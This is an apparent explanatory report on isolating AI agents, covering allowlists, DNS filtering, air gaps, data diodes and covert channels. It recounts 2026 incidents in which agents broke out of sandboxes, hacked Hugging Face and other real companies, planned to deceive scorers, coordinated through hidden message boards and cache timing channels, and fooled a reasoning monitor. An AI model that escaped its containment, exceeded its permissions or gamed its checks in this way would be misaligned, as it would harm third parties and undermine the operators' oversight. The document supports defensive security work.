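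Most work needs a few exceptions, which operators put on an allowlist. The allowlist blocks all other destinations, but an agent can still misuse an approved one, as in the Cowork upload. Read-only web access is also hard to enforce. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) describes OpenAI agents whose environment was supposed to let them read web pages but not change them. In May they found they could write to DSEWiki, an obscure German-language programming wiki. They used it as a message board and kept posting after its administrator began deleting their pages.

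Segmentation divides the internal network into parts with firewalls between them. An agent that takes over a machine in the sandbox segment cannot contact the training cluster or staff laptops unless it can also take over a service that the segments share. In practice, they may share a package server, a login service or a log collector, and any of these can reconnect them.

Operators can also give each job its own credentials, which work only for the resources it needs and expire when it ends. A stolen credential is then of little use, and operators can see in the logs which job used it. But the service that issues the credentials must itself be secure. On 9 July, OpenAI's package server issued agents anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. Short lifetimes would not have helped later, once agents had stolen the server's signing key and could make a new credential whenever they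 needed one.

A machine that cannot contact outside addresses may still be able to exchange data with outside servers through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. When a program looks up a name, a server called a resolver either has the answer or forwards the query to other servers, possibly outside the company. A program can send data out in a forwarded query and receive data in the response. A filtering resolver prevents most of this by answering only queries for names on the allowlist and forwarding no others. The filter has to cover every resolver that the sandbox can contact.

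Operators should enforce all of these rules outside the machine they govern, on a separate gateway or in the system that hosts the sandbox. Otherwise, an agent with administrator rights on the machine could delete them. But an agent that steals a gateway administrator's credentials can still change the rules remotely. On 19 July, agents that had obtained credentials for OpenAI's cloud created load balancers there. Load balancers pass incoming traffic to internal machines, so these may have exposed a small part of the research infrastructure to the internet.

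### Transitive access

A small graph shows why an allowlist can permit much more than it appears to. In this invented example, each arrow means that the machine on the left may open a connection to the one on the right:

```
sandbox        →  package proxy
package proxy  →  internet
package proxy  →  build server
build server   →  training cluster
```

The agent can reach a machine if the arrows lead there and it controls every machine along the way.

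| Machines the agent controls | What it can reach |
|---|---|
| Sandbox | Package proxy |
| Sandbox and package proxy | Package proxy, internet, build server |
| Sandbox, package proxy and build server | Package proxy, internet, build server, training cluster |

The sandbox's allowlist has one entry throughout, and the agent never violates it. A firewall at the sandbox checks only the first connection. To find out what the allowlist permits in practice, operators have to map the connections that every listed service can make, assuming that an agent has taken over each one.

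Removing a network connection is more reliable than strengthening the machine it starts from. If staff load approved packages onto the proxy from another machine, the proxy doesn't need a route to the internet, and an agent that takes over the proxy doesn't gain one. But the agent has to wait whenever it needs a package that nobody has loaded.

The graph shows which systems can open connections, but data also travels back along those connections. Suppose the build server fetched packages from the proxy, reversing the arrow between them. The agent could no longer contact the build server, but it could leave a harmful package for the build server to fetch.

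Shared services also connect machines that have no direct link between them. Two sandboxes can exchange messages without their agents taking over any system if one can write to the proxy and the other can read what it wrote.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's research sandboxes had much the same design. Each run had its own container, and agents fetched software through Artifactory, a JFrog package server that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI provided this access so that models could install software even on tasks with internet access turned off. Some runs could also view web pages through a central web cache.

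The first known stray file dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote to the package server for a purpose OpenAI had not intended. On 8 May, an agent in training had to complete a spreadsheet using documents on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to make the package server fetch them, failed, and accidentally left a file behind. On 12 May, an agent that was missing a protein database file left a note asking any other agent to upload it. By 13 May, other agents had begun finding such notes and adding their own. They could do this without exploiting a software flaw because OpenAI had given them all the same credential for the server.

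By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using information from the message board. The same day, other agents got out through the web cache. They used login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to write to the site and set up a relay there. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the later intrusion. Around this time, an OpenAI team noticed forbidden internet access and an agent using the message board, about six weeks before 8 July, the date from which OpenAI's summary counts the escape.

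On 26 June, agents used another flaw to become administrators of the package server. They created their own accounts and installed add-ons that let them run commands on the server. The agents were taking ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can use a given flaw in a program to write a working attack. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability.

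The next day, a monitoring tool detected a scan of the research network. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

Responders acted more strongly only after the agents' traffic crashed the server late on 4 July. On 5 July, they found the unauthorised account and the add-ons, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They started a rebuilt server without the shared credential, blocked the routes agents had used to become administrators, and restricted the requests agents could make. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not know that the message board existed or understand why the communication mattered.

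OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet again through a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest outside account of what happened next. Two of the three investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, both AI safety groups. They spent six days at OpenAI and obtained about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the new message board, which agents had started on the evening of 8 July. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, and about 1,200 of them used the board.

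Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. Within hours, they worked out how to calculate the secret codes that serve as proof of success. They held the codes back because they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way, and hundreds of them looked for ways to deceive it. OpenAI was not running such a check, so the agents could have cheated successfully by submitting the codes straight away.

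On 9 July, agents took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. Fortune (2026) reports that the customer had left the application open to the public without security, and that Modal's own infrastructure was not compromised. The application gave the agents a more convenient internet connection than the package server did. On 10 July, an agent found working credentials for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

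About 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face. Early on 11 July, one of them uploaded a dataset that caused a company server to disclose some of its passwords. By the afternoon, agents were running commands on the company's production machines, and in under 13 hours they went from one machine to administrator-level access across several clusters. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process users' datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. On 13 July, they changed one repository and proposed the change for its main version, but nobody merged it.

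The attack was already fading by then. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended the runs but do not know which one, so this cannot count as a barrier that worked. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses language models to sort security alerts. When Hugging Face staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff instead used an open-weight model on their own machines.

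Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked the company, as a customer, whether its own data had been affected. On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving the package server's accounts, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. They found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already done so. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, this was when OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

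### How well the accounts agree

OpenAI, Hugging Face and the outside investigators agree on the main sequence of events but differ on some details. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach reports that Hugging Face dates the first recovered command with full control of the Modal application to 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's timeline puts the first confirmed command there at 08:30 and the first confirmed full control at 11:34. OpenAI also counts 14 working Hugging Face credentials found on 10 July, whereas Wijk and colleagues mention two, but neither difference changes which barriers failed.

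The disagreement about motive is more important. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions and inferred that the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions (timeline quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets that seemed related to such tests. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Their conclusion seems more likely because they could read the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from actions. If they are right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would probably not have prevented the attack.

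The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had also taken part in the attack. They caught several of its errors and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their investigation also did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, so the evidence about which internal barriers held comes mostly from OpenAI.

| Barrier | What happened |
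|---|---|
| Block on direct internet connections | Held on 9 July against an agent that controlled its virtual machine |
| Package server | Gave agents a route to the internet in May and again in July, through different flaws |
| Web cache | Let agents write to outside sites on 26 May |
| Separation between runs | Failed from May onwards, because runs shared a server on which they could leave messages |
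| Repairs of 5 and 6 July | Stopped three attempts to reach the internet on 6 July, but failed by 8 July |
| OpenAI's monitoring | Detected the scan in June, but staff let the run continue; led to a shutdown on 19 July, after the intrusion |
| Hugging Face's monitoring | Detected the intrusion after it had begun, which allowed staff to cut off access |

### The missed warnings

People at OpenAI saw the agents misusing the package server in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes the company's admission that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. The clearest case is the 27 June alert, two weeks before the intrusion, when responders correctly identified both the evaluation and the server.

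Stopping that run might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that entered Hugging Face belonged to later runs. OpenAI would also have had to keep the evaluation paused until it understood why agents kept using the server this way. It had a second chance to do that on 5 July, but resumed the evaluation two days later.

OpenAI now has a monitor that reads models' written reasoning, and says the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. More alerts would not have helped in June, when staff had an accurate alert and decided to let the run continue.

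The repairs in July were too narrow because OpenAI closed the routes it knew about but left the package server connected to both the sandboxes and the internet, so the agents needed only one more flaw to get out. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that the notes for a later version of Artifactory list eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI. Patching them one at a time would have left the agents a way out until the last one was fixed. After the intrusion, OpenAI removed the server from its research sandboxes.

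### An escape through name lookups

Two months later, an agent got past OpenAI's strengthened controls without breaking into any server. According to OpenAI's account in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the agent was in training on 20 September and had to find information about a blog post's author. It was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, with no access to the live internet.

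The search tool returned irrelevant results, and the agent's attempts to contact other search engines failed. It guessed that the question came from a public benchmark and found a copy of the benchmark in the stored pages, but did not find the answer there. It then tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. The training environment's name-lookup resolver could still reach the public internet, however. The agent used a public service that accepts questions as name lookups to send the chatbot a message, and received the reply that the capital of France is Paris.

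After confirming that the route worked, it sent 18 more questions. Fourteen included clues from its task, and four asked for ways to search the web or gain wider access. The web proxy had worked as intended, but nobody had closed the equivalent route through DNS.

Even a channel this narrow could leak a small secret. If each lookup carried 100 bytes, a single lookup could carry a 32-byte encryption key. A terabyte of model weights would need 10 billion lookups, which would take about 116 days at 1,000 lookups a second.

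Detection worked much better than it had in June. According to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI sandbox failure allows AI agent to gain internet access* adds that a human reviewer acknowledged the alert within three minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it did not, and staff were confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the acknowledgement. That delay matters because an agent can move from one machine to several clusters in 13 hours.

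In its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, OpenAI assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption was false, and although the second held, detection gave little protection while the run continued. Training had not prevented the behaviour either. OpenAI says that the reward signal already penalised the behaviour correctly, and that the company will not resume training this model.

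Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack were insufficient. OpenAI has since added blocking at two independent layers. It also paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models until it had confirmed the repair and attacked the system again in tests. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, told Bloomberg that the big question was whether OpenAI would patch this gap and restart quickly or look for the root cause. Her question is reasonable because the July repairs lasted less than two days.

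### What agents do with an open connection

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) left the internet open in 122 runs of its cyber tests, which asked agents to attack a cyber range, a network built for practice attacks. The agents had no network barrier to defeat, so the results are evidence of what agents do once they have a route to the internet.

OpenAI describes some of what its models did outside the range. An agent got around request limits and registered accounts with outside DNS and tunnelling providers. Tunnelling makes a private machine reachable from the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol used a public tunnelling service to expose a server inside its test environment. The server held attack code for a known flaw in software on the range. The setup did not work, and there is no evidence that any real DNS resolver contacted the server, which disappeared when the evaluation ended.

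UK AISI judged these actions unsanctioned because they involved real accounts and services outside the range and the task did not require them. They seem to have caused no harm, but they show that an outgoing connection can give outsiders a way in. If the tunnel had worked, strangers on the internet could have contacted a machine holding attack code inside a government test. A firewall that only blocks incoming connections does not prevent this, because the agent opens the tunnel from inside.

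The runs provide little evidence of how often agents would break through a closed network, because none of the networks were closed. They are more informative about tasks that need the live web. For those tasks, operators could let the agent fetch pages but block tunnelling services and account creation. However, the agents on DSEWiki found a way to write through a connection meant only for reading. A stored copy of the web avoids that problem if nothing else in the environment can reach the live web.

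## What does an air gap guarantee, and what can still cross it?

OpenAI's agents got out in July and September through connections that the company had tried to restrict. An air gap removes the connections, so an agent inside has no package proxy or name resolver to exploit. Armed forces, stock exchanges and industrial plant operators use air gaps for some of their most sensitive systems.

### Air gaps and their imitations

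People also call systems "offline" or "isolated" when something much weaker separates them from the internet.

| Arrangement | What blocks outside traffic | What would let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Physical air gap | The absence of any cable or working radio that leads outside | Someone installing a connection |
| Firewall rule | Software that refuses traffic over an existing connection | A changed rule, a stolen administrator's login or a flaw in the firewall |
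| Private cloud network | The cloud provider's software, which keeps customers apart on shared hardware | A changed setting, a stolen login or a flaw in that software |
| Machine believed to be offline | Possibly nothing | Nothing has to change |

A program behind a physical air gap cannot connect itself to the internet by changing a setting, however capable it is, because there is no hardware for the setting to control. This is only true if the operators have also removed or permanently disabled any wireless radios. Most computers contain a Wi-Fi radio, and an agent with administrator rights could turn it back on if the operators had only switched it off in software.

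A private cloud network differs from an air-gapped one because its owners manage it remotely, so a route to its settings always exists. The agents that created load balancers in OpenAI's cloud on 19 July used a route of this kind. Similarly, a network that goes online for an hour a week to fetch updates has no air gap during that hour.

An air gap can surround a single computer or a whole data centre. A gap around a training cluster encloses a busy network, and it does nothing to stop an agent on that network from breaking into neighbouring machines, leaving messages for other runs or altering the code that trains its successor.

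### What an air gap leaves open

An air gap guarantees that nobody can reach the system over an outside network, and that the system cannot reach anybody that way. Data can still cross by other means.

When an employee carries in the coding agent's numerical library on a USB drive, the drive may also bring in something harmful. If the employee then uses the drive on an ordinary computer, it may carry something out.

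Software updates arrive by the same route, often late, so machines inside the air gap may have flaws that have already been fixed elsewhere. Those flaws can help an agent that has escaped from its sandbox. The Trail of Bits agent used unpatched flaws for its first two routes out of a virtual machine. Operators need a regular procedure for bringing in updates to keep these machines patched.

Hardware also comes from outside. A replacement part could contain an undisclosed radio, or firmware that somebody altered before delivery. People go in and out too, and they can bring a phone, plug in a cable for convenience, or act on persuasive output from the model.

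The agent's results are the hardest route to close, because the operators carry them across the gap themselves, along with any harmful code in them. An air-gapped system that trains its successor may produce a complete new model that its owners intend to use outside. Even a perfect air gap does not provide noninterference, because the system's work still affects outsiders.

### Data diodes and inspected transfers

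A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in only one direction. One design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the receiving end. The receiving end cannot send light back, so no software fault or stolen password can reverse the flow.

The diode's direction depends on what it protects. A military network usually needs to stop secrets from leaking, so its diode points inward, allowing unclassified data to enter and nothing to leave. In a factory, blocking outside commands may matter more, so its diode points outward. Managers can see the machinery's readings, but nobody can control it from the office.

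A laboratory that wants to contain a self-improving system has to worry about both the model's weights getting out and outsiders' commands getting in. An inward diode would let in packages and training data and keep the weights from leaving over that link, but the laboratory would need another way to get results out. An outward diode would deliver results and logs and stop outsiders from sending commands, but the model could send out its own weights at the full speed of the link. Installing one of each restores two-way communication, although operators can inspect and limit each direction separately.

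Diodes don't examine the data that passes through them, so an inward diode would let in a package containing harmful code. Diodes are also awkward to use with ordinary software, which relies on the receiver to confirm that each piece of a file has arrived. Without those confirmations, the sender has to repeat data or add error correction. The coding agent would have to install packages from a local store, since it could not request them from outside.

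Staff can inspect the contents of each incoming drive on a separate checking computer, accept only the file types they expect, and copy those files to a clean drive. Converting a document to plain text removes any program hidden in its formatting. Staff can also compare a software package's hash with the one its publisher lists, which would reveal changes made in transit but not harmful code from the publisher. The checking computer is itself a target because it opens untrusted files all day, so staff should wipe it often.

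Outgoing transfers can go through a similar check, but inspection is most useful when the output is small and simple. A reviewer can read a short patch line by line, though they may miss a subtle flaw. A terabyte of weights is too large for anyone to read, and nobody can tell from the numbers how the model will behave.

### How malware has crossed air gaps

The best-known malware to have crossed an air gap is Stuxnet, a worm (a program that spreads by copying itself) discovered in June 2010. It is thought to have reached Iran's Natanz nuclear facility on a USB drive and to have done substantial damage to the country's nuclear programme by attacking industrial control systems. It exploited a flaw in how Windows handled shortcut files that let the malicious code run without anyone opening it, so training staff not to open strange files would not have been enough.

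Stuxnet fits a pattern that the security company ESET (2021) found when it compared all 17 sets of malware then known to target air-gapped networks. All of them used USB drives to cross the gap, attacked Windows computers and did some kind of spying. More than three quarters used malicious shortcut files or Windows' autorun feature, either to get in or to spread once inside. Microsoft had fixed more than 10 critical flaws involving shortcut files over the previous decade, so repairing the one that Stuxnet used did not end the problem.

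Most of the malware relied on employees who didn't know they were helping. The attackers first infected an office computer with internet access. When an employee plugged in a USB drive, the malware copied itself onto it, and the employee later carried the drive across the air gap. There, the malware gathered files and hid them on the drive. The next time the drive was plugged into the office computer, the malware sent the files to the attackers. In a few cases there was no infected office computer, and someone on site seems to have prepared and carried the drive deliberately.

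ESET found no confirmed attack crossing an air gap by sound, light, heat or radio. This is useful evidence, but it covers only malware that somebody discovered and made public. Several of the 17 had been active for years before they were exposed, and air-gapped computers do not send security companies the automatic reports that usually reveal new malware. A radio signal might also leave less evidence than a USB drive. Even so, ESET's advice to deal with the methods attackers actually use before the theoretical ones seems right, and USB drives have remained a problem since the survey. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* describes how a group called GoldenJackal used USB drives to steal data from air-gapped government systems in Europe on at least three occasions.

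An AI agent would have some advantages over this malware. It would start behind the air gap, whereas the attackers first had to get their malware in. A capable agent could also adapt, by examining its surroundings and writing new code without outside instructions. About half of the malware that ESET studied could only send data out, so it was limited to what its makers had programmed in advance, and most of the rest accepted just a few simple commands.

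But the spies had already infected an outside computer or recruited a person to receive the stolen files. An agent with no accomplice would have to get an outside computer to run something it had put on a drive, either through a flaw or because a person trusted it. Operators can make this harder by inspecting any drive that has been inside the air gap before reusing it, and by turning off every feature that runs files automatically.

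### Sound, light, heat and radio

Researchers have shown that software on an isolated computer can also leak data across an air gap by varying something the hardware gives off, such as radio noise or the blinking of a light. A nearby receiver turns the variations back into data. ESET names Mordechai Guri of Ben-Gurion University as one of the most prolific researchers in this field.

The table combines measurements from *LED-it-GO* (2017), which used a hard drive's activity light, and *xLED* (2017), which used the lights on network equipment.

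| Channel | Approximate range | Highest reported rates | What has to receive it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic | 5 to 10 metres | 480 to 4,800 bits a second, depending on the method | Radio equipment, in one case a mobile phone |
| Acoustic | 15 metres | Under 100 bits a second from speakers, about 3 from a hard disk and 0.25 from a fan | A microphone |
| Optical | Line of sight | 15 to 4,000 bits a second | A camera or light sensor |
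| Thermal | 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | The heat sensors in an adjacent computer |

These figures are from 2017 and earlier, so they should not be read as upper limits. Later work includes *RAMBO* (2024), on radio signals from a computer's memory, and *PIXHELL Attack* (2024), on sound from its screen. The rates also come from demonstrations, and in a data centre the heat, noise and radio interference from thousands of machines would presumably slow most of these channels.

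Getting data in is harder than getting it out. *BitWhisper* (2015), the source of the thermal figures, notes that the earlier channels it lists could not carry messages into an isolated network. Its own method worked in both directions, but only between computers next to each other. *LED-it-GO* mentions one exception, in which researchers sent data to malware by shining a blinking laser at an office printer.

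In espionage, the hardest step is often getting the transmitting software onto the isolated machine. An AI system is already there, though a sandbox may keep it from controlling the lights, fans or memory it would need to send a signal. The better place to intervene is the receiver, which has to be within range and listening for the right signal. Operators can ban phones from the room, keep connected computers well away from isolated ones, cover or remove indicator lights, and use rooms without windows. Metal shielding around the room can block most radio signals. These measures are expensive for a whole data centre, so it makes sense to first estimate how much data such a leak could carry.

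### How long a leak takes

The time a leak takes is the size of the data in bits divided by the channel's rate. One terabyte of weights is 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits, and a message of one kilobyte is 8,000 bits. The times in the table are for a channel that runs continuously and without errors.

| Rate | One terabyte of weights | One-kilobyte message |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days | Under a hundredth of a second |
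| 10 kilobits a second | 25 years | 0.8 seconds |
| 4,800 bits a second, the fastest physical channel above | 53 years | 1.7 seconds |
| 10 bits a second | 25,000 years | 13 minutes |
| 1 bit a second | 250,000 years | 2.2 hours |
| 8 bits an hour, the thermal channel | 114 million years | 42 days |

As with the shared cache, a channel of 10 bits a second is too slow to steal the weights in practice, but it can send a thousand characters of text in about 13 minutes. That is enough for several passwords or for instructions to an accomplice. Even the thermal channel could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 32 hours.

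An air gap protects model weights by a large margin. Even if somebody compressed the model to a quarter of its size, the fastest physical channel would need about 13 years to send it. Sending the full terabyte in 93 days would take more than 200 such channels running at once, each with its own undisturbed signal.

A pocket-sized USB drive can hold a terabyte. If copying a terabyte of weights onto it takes two hours and walking to the car takes a few minutes, the average rate is about a gigabit a second, roughly 200,000 times that of the fastest physical channel. Stopping staff from taking drives home therefore matters more than shielding a laboratory's walls against radio.

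The same calculation can help operators set a limit on an outward data diode. At 10 kilobits a second, the diode would pass about 108 megabytes a day, which is plenty for patches and summaries of results, while a terabyte of weights would take 25 years. The limit has to cover all the outputs together, because an agent could divide the weights among them. Operators would also have to inspect the output, because 108 megabytes a day is enough for 108,000 one-kilobyte messages.

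### Machines wrongly believed to be offline

All of this assumes the air gap exists. In several cases disclosed in 2026, AI companies thought a test environment had no internet access when it did.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports on the company's review of 141,006 test runs after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which a player breaks into a practice machine to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Their prompts said that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, but the test environments, supplied by the contractor Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which had noticed.

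In the first incident, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its fictional target and found a real company with the same name on the internet. Over four runs, it took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public registry for Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package in the hour or so it was available. One belonged to a security company, whose credentials the model stole and used to get further in. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

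None of this took great skill. The models used weak passwords, exposed pages and other well-known openings. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time it published had not detected the intrusions.

Other companies had used the same contractor. OpenAI reported on 4 August that one of its models had also attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target. The next day, Meta said that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, in a statement quoted in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026). *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) cites an unnamed source who said that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had also changed the hacked company's internal systems. ComplexDiscovery points out that Meta has not confirmed this.

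Google's case happened in May and became public in September, when the Wall Street Journal reported it. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* explains that a Gemini model guessed a password to enter the service of a real company that shared its fictional target's name. In two other runs, the model searched the web for the name, found other companies' credentials in public repositories and used them. Google says that Gemini stopped each time after realising that the systems were real, but Google is the only source for how quickly it stopped. Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* reports that Google saw no need to disclose the incidents publicly because they had caused no harm.

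In their accounts, none of the companies calls these environments air-gapped. Anthropic wrote that they "should have been sealed off", and OpenAI wrote that the tests were "intended to be isolated from the internet". They were networked machines with the wrong settings, so the incidents are evidence of how misconfigured isolation can fail, but not of how well a physical air gap holds. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) distinguishes the configuration errors at Meta and Anthropic from the zero-day in OpenAI's Hugging Face case.

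The total number of incidents is unclear. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces the problem to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its three incidents involved a different scenario. The Record notes that Irregular gave no total and used words such as "several" and "a handful".

### Checking that a machine is offline

A misconfigured machine can go unnoticed because incidents are rare. Irregular reports them in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, often after hundreds of steps. Anthropic's first review found incidents in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. These figures count attacks on real systems, not open connections. A machine could be online for thousands of runs without a model using the connection, so a long record without incidents is poor evidence that the machine is offline.

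Searching old transcripts can also miss incidents. In a September follow-up, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems. The first search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, going far beyond its cyber tests, and found nothing else as serious. Checking for a connection before each run would have taken much less work. Operators can do this by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment, using every route they can think of. A failed attempt does not prove that no route exists, but in these cases even a basic check should have found one. For a physical air gap, someone also has to inspect the cables and radios.

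Telling a model that it is offline when it isn't may be dangerous, because it gives the model a reason to treat real companies as fictional. In July, Anthropic gave this as the main explanation for the attacks. It withdrew much of that claim in September, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers had rerun Mythos 5 from points in the original transcript, with edits that made it clearer that the internet was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company and assumed that attacking it was allowed. When researchers added clues that the attack was not allowed, the model attacked much less often.

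The false statement in the prompt therefore seems to be only part of the explanation. Anthropic now also blames recklessness and biased reasoning, meaning that the models interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. It has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation.

The models' reasoning could also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after the fact, missed the Mythos 5 case because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A monitor should use the network's own records to judge whether an action is real, because the model's account may be wrong.

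Irregular reasonably argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers have it and a test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But the argument does not apply well to these tests. The companies believed they had commissioned offline tests, and in the scenario with the clashing name, Irregular had given the models internal addresses for the practice target. The clash would have been harmless on a network with no route out.

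## How do laboratories isolate frontier training and test the isolation?

OpenAI now trains its most capable models on a network that it designed to have no route to the public internet. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October 2026, describes the network and how the company used its own models to try to break out of it. The environment was already in use by 20 September, when the agent that reached a chatbot through name lookups escaped from it.

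### OpenAI's offline world

Agents in training still have web browsers, tools for operating a computer and somewhere to run code. They visit copies of web pages that OpenAI saved and indexed in advance, so they can practise searching and using applications but cannot post to a real wiki. According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, agents may communicate only with other authorised agents. OpenAI considers the live internet unnecessary for training and for "most evaluation", which implies that some evaluations still use it.

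Software also has to come from inside the boundary, for example from an internal server that staff have loaded in advance. Stored copies work better for packages than for web pages because a published version of a package rarely changes. The copy is as good as the original unless the agent needs a version that nobody saved.

Several layers enforce the boundary. Diario TI lists restricted containers, lightweight virtual machines, identity controls, traffic filters, network segmentation and systems that stop a run when they detect dangerous activity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds network and cloud perimeters that cut the whole cluster off from the internet. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already set out the underlying principle in August. An agent that takes over one workload or supporting service should not gain access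 through it to the internet or another internal network, a requirement the package server had not met.

The layers are probably less independent than they look in a list. An attacker who controls the host can bypass both the container and the virtual machine, and one network administrator's credentials might be enough to change both the traffic filters and the segmentation.

Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI also kept some outside connections for metrics, logging and authentication. The environment is therefore a tightly restricted network, not an air gap. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* quotes OpenAI's standard, which is that it must always be able to prevent "unauthorised, arbitrary access" to the live internet. The word "arbitrary" makes this weaker than a ban on all contact.

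### How OpenAI attacked its own network

OpenAI asked teams of AI agents to try to reach the live internet, cross an internal security boundary, or pass information between environments that should be isolated from each other. The fullest account of the set-up is Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*. The agents ran on some of OpenAI's most capable models, including the then-unreleased GPT-6 Astra Cyber, and worked together in parallel. OpenAI gave them source code, configuration details and documents describing possible vulnerabilities, and ran the tests on isolated copies of its research infrastructure.

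Some tests assumed that a breach had already happened. The agent started outside its sandbox, past the monitors and in full control of the host, and had to find out whether it could still reach the internet. This is a good way to test the outer layers, because an agent that spends all its effort on the virtual machine never reaches the firewall.

The campaign used hundreds of billions of tokens. SandboxEscapeBench gave Claude Mythos Preview at most 100 million tokens per attempt, so even 200 billion would be enough for 2,000 attempts at that limit.

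**Escapes from virtual machines.** DIGIT's *OpenAI Report Reveals How AI Models Escape Security Controls* (2026) describes how the agents combined software flaws to escape lightweight virtual machines and run code on the host. The Trail of Bits agent had crashed a machine of this type, Firecracker, but had not escaped it, so it was unclear whether the smaller amount of code would stop a capable agent or only slow it down. OpenAI's result suggests that it only slows agents down, at least those with the source code and a very large budget.

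**Paths to the internet.** OpenAI says its agents found vulnerabilities in "almost every one" of the services that still had limited internet access. In one experiment, an agent contacted an authentication service over a connection the firewall allowed, then made the service retrieve an external web address, which is another example of transitive access. Flaws in the logging and monitoring services are especially worrying because an agent that took one over might be able to reach the internet and hide that it had done so.

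ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the agents found no route "they could easily exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This does not rule out routes that were difficult to exploit or routes that the monitors would have detected. Routes of the second kind are safe only if someone acts quickly on the alert, which nobody did in September.

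**Communication between isolated tasks.** Agents in separate virtual machines on the same host exchanged made-up secrets without a network or any shared file that they could write to. One agent signalled by slowing the other's reads from the processor's shared cache, a timing channel that seL4's proofs do not rule out. The agents also signalled through bursts of writing to shared storage, competition for processor time, and a store of website security certificates that the offline replacement for the internet had introduced.

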